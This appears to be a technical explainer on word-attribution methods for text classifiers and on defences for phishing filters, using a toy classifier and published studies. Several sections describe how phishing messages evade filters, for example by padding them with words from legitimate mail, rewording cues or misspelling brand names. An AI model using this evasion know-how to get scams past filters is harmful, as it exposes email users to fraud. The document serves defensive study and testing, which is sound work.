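A plot can show that a message crossed the decision boundary, but not which word caused it to cross. To find that word, attribution methods score each word in the message by its contribution to the decision. They do this by comparing the message with altered versions of itself. Different methods alter the message in different ways, so they can rank the same words differently.

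### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method deletes a word, runs the classifier on the remaining text and takes the fall in probability as the word's score. TextFooler uses this method to decide which words to replace first. In the toy message with three phishing cues, the money amount scores 0.32, "urgent" 0.22 and "click" 0.17.

These add up to 0.71. Deleting all three words together lowers the probability by almost the same amount, 0.70 (from 0.82 to 0.12), but the near match is a coincidence. If the message also contained other evidence that added 3 to its logit, its probability would be 0.99, and the single deletions would lower it by only 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. Deleting all three words would lower it by 0.26, more than three times the sum. Each single deletion has little effect because it leaves the message on the flat top of the sigmoid.

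Words that duplicate each other cause a worse error. If a classifier outputs 0.9 when a message contains "urgent" or "immediately" and 0.1 when it contains neither, deleting either word from a message with both leaves the output at 0.9. Both words score 0, although together they account for the whole decision.

### LIME: fitting a simple model to altered copies

LIME, a method from 2016, deletes words in combination. As the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes it, the method has four steps:

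1. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing or masked.
2. It runs every copy through the classifier.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of words present in each copy.

Fitting means choosing the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

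sum over all copies of closeness × (classifier's probability − linear model's prediction)²

Each word's coefficient is its score. The toy message has three cues, so there are eight possible copies, ranging from one with all three cues to one with none. If every copy has the same weight, a word's coefficient is the average probability for the four copies with the word minus the average for the four without it. For the money amount, that is 0.61 − 0.29, or 0.32. The coefficient is 0.23 for "urgent" and 0.18 for "click".

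A real email has too many word combinations to try them all, so LIME samples them. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) cites earlier work showing that this sampling is unstable for text, so two runs on the same email can produce different scores.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. For a text classifier, they divide the change in output among the words of a message. The calculation starts with the words removed, adds them back one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each word raised the output when it was added.

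Three cues can be added in six orders. "Urgent" adds 0.17 when it is added first, 0.27 when it follows only the money amount, 0.25 when it follows only "click", and 0.22 when it is added last. It comes first in two orders and last in two, so its average is 0.22. The money amount gets 0.31 and "click" gets 0.17. The scores always add up to the total change, here 0.70, because the gains in each order add up to it. In the message with a probability of 0.99, the scores are 0.11, 0.08 and 0.07, which add up to the total change of 0.26. In the example with duplicate words, "urgent" and "immediately" each get 0.4 instead of 0.

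A word's deletion score measures how much the word adds to the classifier's score when all the other words are already present. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relates deletion scores to Shapley values for an image cut into 196 patches. A patch's deletion score has a weight of 1/196 in its Shapley value, and the rest of the value depends on what the patch adds to smaller sets of patches.

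The toy classifier is linear on the logit scale, so the order makes no difference. Each word gets credit equal to its weight: 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9. These add up to 3.5, the difference between the empty message's logit of −2.0 and this message's 1.5.

All of these figures compare the message with one that lacks the cues. Another common choice is to compare it with average mail. For a linear classifier whose words occur independently, the formula is

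score = weight × (count in this message − average count)

If 20% of messages contain "urgent" once, the word's score is 1.1 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.88, instead of 1.1. If 80% contained it, as they might in a folder of reported scams, the score would be 0.22. Words missing from a message also get scores. If 30% of messages contain "meeting" once, its absence adds 1.6 × 0.3, or 0.48, to this message's score for phishing, which a display that highlights only the words present would leave out.

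Twenty words have more than a million combinations, so SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, estimates them from a sample.

### Gradient-based scores

Someone with access to the classifier's weights can calculate a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a small change in an input number. In the toy classifier, the gradient of the logit for each word is the word's weight. The gradient of the probability is the weight times the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.15 for the toy message. Multiplying this gradient by the word's count, known as gradient times input, gives scores of 0.22, 0.16 and 0.13. The scores add up to less than the full drop in probability from 0.82 to 0.12 because the sigmoid is flatter at 0.82 than over most of that range.

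Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over many points on a straight line between a baseline, such as an empty message, and the real message. The method then multiplies this average by the difference between the two. In the toy message, the average slope is 0.20.

| Method, measured on the probability | Money amount | "urgent" | "click" | Sum (total change 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
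| Deletion | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Shapley values | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

The methods agree on the ranking because the toy classifier only adds up weights. They may disagree on a neural network. A neural network also represents each word by hundreds of numbers, so a word's gradient is a long list that has to be reduced to one score. That score can be the list's average, its length (the square root of the sum of squares), or its dot product with the word's embedding, among other options. The length is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for phishing or against it.

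### Why attention weights are a weaker guide

An attention head assigns each word a share of its attention, and software can display these shares as highlights. A share measures how much the head copies from a word's position, but not what it copies or which label the copied information favours, so the highlights alone don't establish which words drove a decision.

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, showed that a classifier can give most of its attention to meaningless tokens. They added four, the letters A to D, to every film review and let the model attend only to these and to the first five words. In one version of the model, 68% of the attention in positive reviews went to "A", and 93% in negative reviews went to "B", "C" and "D". The letters were the same in every review, so they contained no evidence about the film. The model had learned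 to encode the label in the pattern of attention.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's predictions, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as still contested. One side found that changing the attention weights often barely changed a classifier's predictions, and the other replied that this doesn't rule out every use of attention as an explanation. Combining attention with other measurements makes it more useful. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that simple averages over all heads were unreliable. They used deletion experiments to learn how much each head's attention should count, and the result matched methods that need many deletions per text. Head-based Token Attribution likewise multiplies attention by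 the label information that a head copies.

### Testing the methods on planted shortcuts

Planted shortcuts can also test attribution methods, because the researchers know which words a good method should find. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and enlarged each by 20% with examples in which invented symbols determined the label. There were three kinds of shortcut:

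- **Single symbol:** one symbol means positive and another means negative.
- **Symbol in context:** the symbol determines the label only if another special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both symbols are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts whose labels depended only on the symbols, the trained models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The symbols must therefore have been the most important items in those texts, so a good method should rank them at the top. The table gives the share of planted symbols that each method found, averaged over the three collections. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word.

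| Method | BERT: single symbol | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single symbol | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for each model | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

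Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT and poor for the LSTM, while gradient times input was better for the LSTM. LIME found single symbols in both models but missed about a quarter of the symbols in the two-part shortcuts. A score near 0.5 on the two-part shortcuts can mean that a method reliably finds one symbol and ranks the other low. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go an average of 26 words down the LSTM's gradient-length ranking to find both parts of the in-context shortcut.

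Small differences in how a method was set up mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging BERT's gradient instead of taking its length cut the score for single symbols from 0.99 to 0.41. The results of integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the choice of baseline.

The results come from one training run per model. The test used an invented symbol that determines the label, which is a much cleaner cue than "urgent". It did not include Shapley values, single-word deletion or attention.

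Later tests on other models only partly repeat the earlier ones. Eshuijs and colleagues used their planted actors' names to compare three methods on GPT-2, measuring how well each method's scores separated a planted name from a random one in 1,000 positive reviews. LIME and Head-based Token Attribution did better than integrated gradients at every frequency of the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test gradient length, the best method for BERT in 2021.

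Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 version, on random strings of words or punctuation with random labels, so there was no planted cue to find. An unbiased explanation method should then be equally likely to give its top score to any of the 20 positions. They measured departure from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while five other methods, including LIME and SHAP, scored between 0.07 and 0.37. Overall, explanations of ModernBERT showed less bias towards particular positions than those of BERT, but more towards particular words.

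These results may be compatible with those of 2021, since a gradient could point to a strong cue where there is one and to an arbitrary position where there isn't. In a mail filter, a highlighted word is therefore weak evidence that the word drove the decision, unless the same method does not highlight it in other messages. Kamp and colleagues also found that two common checks failed to reveal the plain gradient's bias. These checks measure how the probability changes when only the top-ranked words remain or when they are removed.

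### Altered copies that nobody would write

Deletion and LIME both test a classifier on text with words removed. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad". The classifier learned from ordinary sentences, so its output on a fragment may reflect how unusual the fragment is as well as which words are missing. LIME fits its linear model to these outputs, so any resulting error carries over into its scores.

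According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a faithful attribution's scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind the model met in training. The planted-shortcut test gave a result consistent with this. LIME worked better on BERT when it replaced missing words with the marker for an unknown word instead of BERT's mask symbol. On short reviews with the in-context shortcut, it found 88% of the symbols with the unknown-word marker and 62% with the mask. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the classifier had seen the unknown-word marker during its training for the task, but not the mask.

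XPROB, from Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, builds the copies from real sentences instead:

1. It searches a collection of 20,000 real reviews for the 80 that are most similar to the text but have the opposite label.
2. It inserts a word from the text into one of these reviews, or replaces a stretch of the review with it. It chooses the place by counting how often the word occurs next to the same neighbours in the collection.
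3. It repeats this with more words, so the reviews gradually come to resemble the text and cross the decision boundary on the way.
4. When it has about 400 copies, it fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does.

The linear model then matched the classifier more closely. For BERT, the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.78 with XPROB and 0.51 with LIME on Yelp reviews, and 0.83 and 0.69 on Amazon reviews. Word scores were also more consistent. When Cai and colleagues placed the same word in five similar sentences about food, the typical variation in its score for neutral nouns such as "soup" was 0.019 with XPROB and 0.062 with LIME. For adjectives it was 0.082 and 0.109.

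XPROB's scores also worked better for changing a prediction. Removing the words that supported BERT's label on Amazon reviews and adding words that opposed it lowered the model's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.35 for LIME. Part of that advantage comes from XPROB's ability to suggest words that are not in the text, which LIME can't do. Some of the edited copies are still ungrammatical, such as "desserts were the very bland", because the program checks only one word on either side of each edit.

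For each pattern of missing words, LIME-LLM has a language model write one new sentence that fills the gaps and leaves all other words unchanged. Mihaila and colleagues compared its scores with words that people had marked as important in 150 texts. Its ROC-AUC was 0.68 for sentiment and 0.63 for hate speech, compared with 0.51 and 0.34 for LIME. These figures measure agreement with people, but a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark. If a phishing filter had learned to use "enron" as a sign of legitimate mail, a faithful attribution would highlight that word and score badly on such a test.

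Realistic copies also change what a score means. Replacing "urgent" with "important" compares two words, while deleting "urgent" compares the word with a gap. Neither method is wrong, but their scores are not interchangeable.

### The genuine sign-in notice

Sajad (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, trained a DistilBERT filter that was 98.1% accurate on ordinary test emails and used LIME scores to explain its decisions. In one published example, the filter labelled a genuine email as phishing with a probability of 0.59. The email reported a sign-in from an unknown device and asked the recipient to secure the account by opening the official app.

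Of the ten words LIME found most influential, "your" ranked first. It raised the probability, as did "update", "security", "secure", "app" and "account", while "official" and "activity" lowered it. Genuine security notices often contain the words that raised it, so the filter is likely to make the same mistake again. Its owner can test this by scoring other companies' genuine notices and counting how many the filter flags.

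A careful reader would see that a message sending people to an app they already have is safer than one sending them to a link. The list hides this because LIME splits the instruction into "official", which counts against phishing, and "app", which counts for it. The published table also gives only the direction of each word's effect, not its size. A probability of 0.59 is a logit of 0.36, so a single word may have decided the label, but the table doesn't show which one.

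The framework then passes the LIME words to a small language model, which writes an explanation for the user. For this notice, the explanation cited urgency tactics. The email contains "immediately", but that word was not among the ten in the list. The language model may have mentioned urgency because its prompt included an instruction to connect the words to typical signs of phishing, such as urgency. Thirty volunteers who tried the system rated its explanations 4.34 out of 5 for clarity, but they were not asked to check whether the explanations accurately described the classifier's decisions.

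The opposite error is harder to explain with highlights. The filter classified a phishing email about a subscription renewal as legitimate with 0.71 confidence. The email was calmly worded, and the highlighted words were mostly ordinary ones, such as "review", "details" and "issue", that counted towards "legitimate". Highlights can't show that the email lacked threats and deadlines, because they only mark words it contains.

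### Comparing scores before and after a rewording

Sajad also compared attributions for a threatening account notice before and after small edits, mainly misspellings. With an ordinary DistilBERT, the phishing probability fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, but LIME's score for the unchanged word "your" rose from 0.05 to 0.41. Some or all of this rise could come from the slope of the sigmoid rather than from the model relying more on "your". The sigmoid is about four times as steep at 0.96 as at 0.99, and the ratio could be more than eight because the probabilities are rounded. The same effect on the logit would therefore produce a score several times larger after the edit. Scores on the logit scale avoid this problem.

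A word's apparent effect also depends on the method. On the original notice, "team" and "actions" counted against phishing according to LIME and for it according to integrated gradients. A comparison should therefore use one method with the same settings and baseline for both versions. It also needs a measure of noise, which for LIME means scoring the unedited text several times with different random copies. Sajad judged stability by eye. Highlights can also differ between classifiers without any rewording, as they did for the two Hertfordshire models, which had no top words in common.

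In the toy classifier, the comparison is exact. Take the rewording in which a substitute for the money amount has a weight of 0.6 and a substitute for "urgent" has a weight of 0.3:

| Version | Money amount or substitute | "urgent" or substitute | "click" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Reworded | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Change | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | −1.7 |

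The changes in the word scores add up to the fall in the logit. This also holds for Shapley values and integrated gradients in any model if the baseline stays the same. In a neural network, the score for "click" would probably change too, because its effect depends on the words around it. If a paraphrase reorders whole sentences, there may be no matching words to compare, so it makes more sense to add up the scores within each phrase.

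The label changes only when both the money amount and "urgent" are reworded. The filter still flags the message when only the money amount is reworded (logit 0.6) or only "urgent" is reworded (logit 0.7). The money amount's score fell most in the table, but that doesn't prove it caused the label to change by itself.

The reliable way to test which words caused a decision is to edit them, separately and together, and score each version. Attribution can help choose which edits to try. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a neural network with the effect of changing those features directly. For linear classifiers built on the features, SHAP scores were a poor substitute for making the changes. Their correlation with the measured effects was only 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction, which is indistinguishable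 from zero. Features inside a network are not words, so these figures don't carry over directly to word scores.

Even a successful edit shows only that the classifier reacts to a word, not whether the word is real evidence of phishing or a quirk of the training emails. Telling the two apart requires other messages. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns that recur in them but are not logically needed for the task. It writes each pattern as a small true-or-false program that can run on any text, and a later stage tests the candidates by editing texts. The patterns can concern structure or the relation between parts of a text as well as single words, so the search can cover shortcuts, such as a particular layout, that have no single word to highlight.

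## How retraining moves the boundary

The obvious way to fix a filter that misses known rewordings is to add reworded phishing emails to the training data and retrain it. If the substitute for "urgent" in the toy classifier has a weight of 0.3, and the added emails double its frequency in phishing, naive Bayes raises its weight by ln 2, or about 0.7, to 1.0. The message with substitutes for both "urgent" and the money amount goes from a logit of −0.2 to 0.5, so the filter now flags it. An honest email that contains the substitute for "urgent" goes from −0.5 to 0.2, so the filter flags that too.

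### Training on paraphrases that cause errors

Instead of waiting for attackers, a developer can train a program to find the rewordings. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, did this with a method called TPRL. Like Roth and colleagues, they trained a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, but they used the results to strengthen the classifier. The reward was

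reward = 0.5 × (1 − probability of the true label) + 0.5 × mutual implication

Mutual implication is the average of an entailment model's estimates of the probability that the paraphrase follows from the original and the probability that the original follows from the paraphrase. Paraphrases with a value below 0.5 were dropped, the rest were added to the training data, and a new classifier was trained from scratch. The cut-off is lenient, because a paraphrase that omits a deadline still scores about 0.5 even though the entailment holds in only one direction.

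They tested five language models on film reviews, news topics, hate speech and offensive tweets. Retraining raised accuracy on TPRL's paraphrases, but every model still got more than half of them wrong:

| Classifier | Accuracy on paraphrases before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| BERT, large | 41.5% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| RoBERTa, large | 40.3% | 49.2% |
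| DeBERTa, large | 34.7% | 47.8% |

After retraining, accuracy on the ordinary text in the original test sets rose in 19 of 23 comparisons, and the largest loss was 1.4 points.

Some of the remaining errors are probably correct answers scored against wrong labels. Three people checked 36 of the paraphrased film reviews and judged that 72% had kept their sentiment. By that estimate, the recorded label is wrong for about a quarter of them, and retraining on such texts teaches the classifier wrong labels. The problem was worse with a rival method that rewrites texts in another style, where only 32% of the 31 checked reviews had kept their sentiment. Training on its output raised the smaller BERT's accuracy on such rewrites from 30.6% to 54.3%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary film reviews by 3 points. The larger RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 49.9%, which is no better than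 guessing.

### Weak attacks flatter a retrained model

A retrained model's measured robustness also depends on how hard the tester tries to break it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, either to rank search results or to rate a chatbot's answers. An attack on a search model succeeds if editing an irrelevant passage moves it to the top of the results.

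Researchers trained one search model to resist small edits such as typos and swapped words, then attacked it with two versions of the same search procedure. The stronger version could examine 16 times as many candidate texts.

| Model | Success of the weaker search | Success of the stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| With the extra training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

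A researcher who ran only the weaker search would wrongly conclude that the training had nearly solved the problem. The training only made the attack harder, raising the average number of edits from 63 to 263, with each failed attack counted as 512. The edits often garbled the passage, which matters less to a search spammer than to a phisher, whose message has to convince a reader. The success rates therefore do not carry over to email, but a weak search can overstate a classifier's robustness there too.

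Training against one kind of edit often did little against another. After the models that reorder search results were trained against inserted sentences, only 0.2% of insertions raised a passage's score, down from 21.1%, but word swaps guided by the models' weights succeeded every time, up from 97.9%. Training a model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores helped least, so Tamber and colleagues left it out of their combined method. But none of their attacks was a paraphrase, so their result is weak evidence about whether such training would protect a filter from paraphrased scams. The combined method kept performance on ordinary ranking tests within a point of the original.

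### A guarantee over a list of synonyms

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, because a different attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Certified robustness gives a lower limit. The defender fixes a list of permitted substitutes for each word, and a text is certified if there is a proof that no combination of these substitutions changes the classifier's label.

For a linear classifier the proof is one sum:

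lowest possible logit = b + the sum, over the words, of the smallest weight on each word's list

In the toy message, suppose the money amount has one substitute with a weight of 0.6, "urgent" has one with a weight of 0.3, and "click" has none. The lowest logit is −2.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.2, which is below the boundary, so the message has no certificate. If retraining raises the two substitute weights to 1.0 and 0.8, the lowest logit is 0.7 and no permitted swaps can move the message below the boundary. A text with ten replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has about 3.5 billion versions, but finding the lowest logit requires only ten minimums, one for each word.

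In a neural network, a word's effect depends on its neighbours, so the minimums for individual words cannot simply be added together. One method calculates the range of numbers that the permitted swaps could produce in the first layer, then passes that range through each later layer. The ranges widen as they pass through the layers, so the method may fail to certify a text whose label no permitted swap could change. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the text with randomly chosen substitutes and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no permitted swap can change the result, up to a small stated chance of error. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, list certification as one of three main families of defence, alongside adversarial training and detection, and cite work on it from 2019 to 2024.

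The guarantee covers only the word swaps on the lists. It doesn't cover deleting a deadline, or a paraphrase that merges two sentences or turns an order into a question, and nobody can list every sentence with a given meaning. Longer lists can also allow swaps that change the meaning. If a list lets "cheap" replace "expensive", the certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same even though the meaning has changed, which is the error that contrast sets are designed to detect.

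### Keeping unrelated words apart

Retraining a neural classifier changes its word embeddings as well as its decision boundary. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists words' nearest neighbours in embedding space before and after training. The training set contained only Amazon reviews in which "book" went with a positive label and "movie" with a negative one. Before training, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "fooled". A flat boundary that puts "disappointing" on the negative side will then put "movie" there too.

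Their remedy, NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, since the original model had never seen the labels. One version adds a penalty to the training objective:

objective = classification error + λ × the sum of (weight now − weight at the start)²

Another method penalises changes in each word's embedding. Two more keep the language model frozen: one trains only the last layer, and the other also trains a set of numbers that the model receives as a prompt. In the table, "pattern absent" means reviews that contain "book" or "movie" without the link to a label.

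| Training | Accuracy, pattern present | Accuracy, pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Language model frozen | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changed embeddings | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on changed weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Frozen, with adjustable prompt | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary, on data without the pattern | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The penalty on weights lowered the score by 0.4 points where the shortcut worked and raised it by 38 points where it didn't. On a collection of toxic comments, where the planted word was "people", the score fell by 1.7 points where the shortcut worked and rose by 31 where it didn't.

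This corrects a false association between a word and a label, but a phisher can also exploit a true one. If "urgent" is real evidence of phishing, NFL isn't meant to remove its weight, and a message that leaves the word out still scores lower. Chew and colleagues did not test rewording attacks. They note that the method can't correct a bias the language model learned before it was trained on any labels.

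### Weights that cannot be negative

Padding a message with words from legitimate mail works because those words have negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) prevents this by setting any weight that falls below zero during training back to zero. The bias then has to be negative, and the filter flags a message only when its cue weights add up to more than the size of the bias. In the toy classifier, "meeting" would get a weight of 0, so adding it to the three-cue message would leave the logit at 1.5 instead of lowering it to −0.1.

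The tests used two public collections of email. An attacker who knew the weights could get every spam message past ordinary logistic regression by adding seven words in one collection and four in the other. No added word helped against the constrained filter, but that filter performed much worse on unattacked mail. The false positive rates below are estimates from the published precision and recall and the share of spam in each collection.

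| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Spam caught | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | Ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | about 5% |
| TREC 2006 | Non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | about 15% |
| TREC 2007 | Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | about 0.2% |
| TREC 2007 | Non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | about 7% |

False alarms rise because a word such as "meeting" can no longer offset mentions of money and a deadline in an honest message. Fleshman and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy is acceptable where attacks are routine, and suggest keeping both models and switching to the constrained one during an attack. Even the smaller of these increases in false alarms would be hard to accept in a filter that deletes mail.

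The non-negative weight constraint doesn't protect against edits that remove a cue. An edit changes the logit by w·Δx, which can't be negative if the edit only adds words. Removing "urgent" sets one entry of Δx to −1, which lowers the logit by the word's full weight of 1.1. Replacing a cue with a synonym removes one word and adds another, so rewording can still move the toy message across the boundary.

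Even the protection against added words depends on how the filter processes a message. If it rescales each message's word values to a fixed length, extra words shrink the value of every cue. If it reads only the first 32 tokens, as Tang and Li's classifiers did, extra words can push the cues past that limit. Fleshman and colleagues saw a mild form of this displacement when they applied the constraint to a malware detector. Padding let 95.4% of the malicious files evade the ordinary version and 0.6% evade the constrained one. Those few evaded it because the padding displaced filler at the end of the file, which the model had learned to treat as slightly suspicious.

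### Cleaning the text first

Other defences leave the boundary where it is and change the text before it is classified. Before classifying each email, Kulal and colleagues corrected its spelling and split words that had been run together. They then used an attack program to add typos and look-alike characters to phishing emails until a classifier let them through, cleaned the emails that got through and classified them again. The table gives the share that the classifier recognised as phishing after cleaning.

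| Classifier | Basic cleaning | With spelling correction and word splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16% | 94% |
| Random forest | 16% | 87% |
| Small neural network | 18% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbours | 17% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 85% | 78% |

The two columns cover different emails because the program attacked each version of a classifier separately. Its search also did not account for the correction step. An attacker who did account for it could look for misspellings that the corrector turns into the wrong word.

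On ordinary mail from a later period, the F1 score rose in 9 of 15 combinations of classifier and word representation and fell in 6. For the small neural network, recall rose from 90.1% to 93.1%, but the estimated false positive rate also rose, from 3.6% to 5.5%. A spelling corrector also changes legitimate names and product codes that are not in its dictionary, which may account for some of the increase in false positives. It leaves synonyms unchanged because they are already spelled correctly.

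### Spotting altered text

Tuck and Verma's GPS adds a second classifier to detect altered texts. GPS ranks a text's words by their influence on the first classifier, hides the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far the text's embedding moves each time. The embeddings of altered texts moved about twice as far as those of unaltered ones (average cosine distance 0.028 versus 0.014). A small neural network uses these distances to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

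The detector was right 88.5% of the time on average across three datasets, two language models and three attack programs, with a range of 75.5% to 96.8%. The five results below 85% all came from BERT-Attack, which picks replacement words that fit the context. When trained only on misspellings, the detector had an F1 score of 0.65 on BERT-Attack's texts. The test did not include free paraphrases, which may be harder to detect.

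Half of the test texts were altered, which makes any detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be if altered texts were rare. If the detector has the same error rate on altered and unaltered texts, and 1% of real mail is altered, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Its output is therefore more useful as one piece of evidence than as a verdict.

### Evidence that wording cannot change

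Phishing emails usually claim to come from someone, and *PiMRef* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that checks this claim against the sender's address. One model finds the phrases in which the sender claims an identity and the phrases that ask the reader to act. A second model matches the claimed identity to an entry in a list of organisations and their official email domains. The detector flags an email if the sender's domain doesn't match the official one and the email asks the reader to act.

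PiMRef flagged 1.2% of legitimate emails in one public collection. It caught 91% and 86% of the phishing in two others, and 99% of 14,672 phishing emails that a language model had tailored to individual researchers. A detector that learned from features of past emails flagged 2.0% of the legitimate emails, and caught 54% and 26% of the phishing in the other two collections and none of the tailored emails. When PiMRef no longer required an email to contain a request for action before flagging it, its false positive rate rose to 13.8%, presumably because organisations often send legitimate mail through other companies' servers.

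Paraphrasing the requests lowered the share that the first model recognised only from 90% to 88%, and a TextFooler attack on their verbs didn't lower it at all. Misspelling brand names had a larger effect, and the second model matched only 73% to 92% of the misspelled names, depending on the kind of typo.

In a trial on five volunteers' university mail, 92% of PiMRef's alarms were correct, but the researchers had sent 145 of the 164 phishing emails. With only the 19 genuine attacks and the same 14 or so false alarms, about 58% of the alarms would have been correct.

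PiMRef needs an explicit claim to check, so it misses emails with a vague sender or an implied request. It also can't check an organisation that isn't on its list, and a message from a compromised account at the real organisation would pass. Evidence from domains was useful in PhishFuzzer too, though partly because of how its creators had generated them.

### Why the attacker adapts

All these defences face an opponent who reacts to them. Fleshman and colleagues trace the study of this problem to Dalvi and colleagues, who in 2004 modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains points when a message gets through and loses points for every change to it, and the filter's owner loses points for each mistake. A good filter in this game does well against the spammer's best response, and it may not be the filter that does best on past mail.

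The toy classifier is enough to play a few rounds. Suppose that adding "meeting" or rewording "click" costs the sender 1, rewording "urgent" costs 2, and rewording the money amount costs 3, because each change takes effort or makes the scam less convincing. The sender of the three-cue message takes the cheapest route through:

| Filter | Cheapest route | Cost | Honest mail it newly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
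| Original, boundary at a logit of 0 | Add "meeting" | 1 | |
| Weight of "meeting" set to 0 | Reword the money amount, or both "urgent" and "click" | 3 | A meeting note that mentions an urgent payment |
| Boundary also lowered to −0.6 | Reword the money amount and "click" | 4 | Any message whose only cue is a sum of money |

In the last round, the filter flags ordinary receipts, which leads a sender who values delivery at 3.5 to give up even though evasion is still possible.

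Retraining on the attacker's latest messages has the same side effect. The toy weight of −1.6 for "meeting" means the word is five times as frequent in honest mail as in phishing. If phishers pad their messages until the frequencies are equal, naive Bayes gives the word a weight of 0 after retraining. If they overshoot and use it three times as often as honest senders do, the weight becomes +1.1. An honest email about a meeting has then moved 2.7 points towards "phishing", although its author changed nothing. Lowd and Meek saw this effect in 2005, when random dictionary words already counted as signs of spam.

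Retraining can recover only so much when phishing and honest mail share the same wording. If a filter uses only wording, the share of phishing it catches minus the share of honest mail it flags can't exceed the share of phishing whose wording doesn't overlap with that of honest mail. If the overlap reaches 60%, a filter that flags 1% of honest mail can catch at most 41% of phishing. Liu and colleagues argue that attackers can change their wording more easily than defenders can learn the new patterns, which increases the overlap. The overlap is limited because a scam still has to name a believable sender and ask the reader for something, and it is likely to fool fewer people if it is vague about either.
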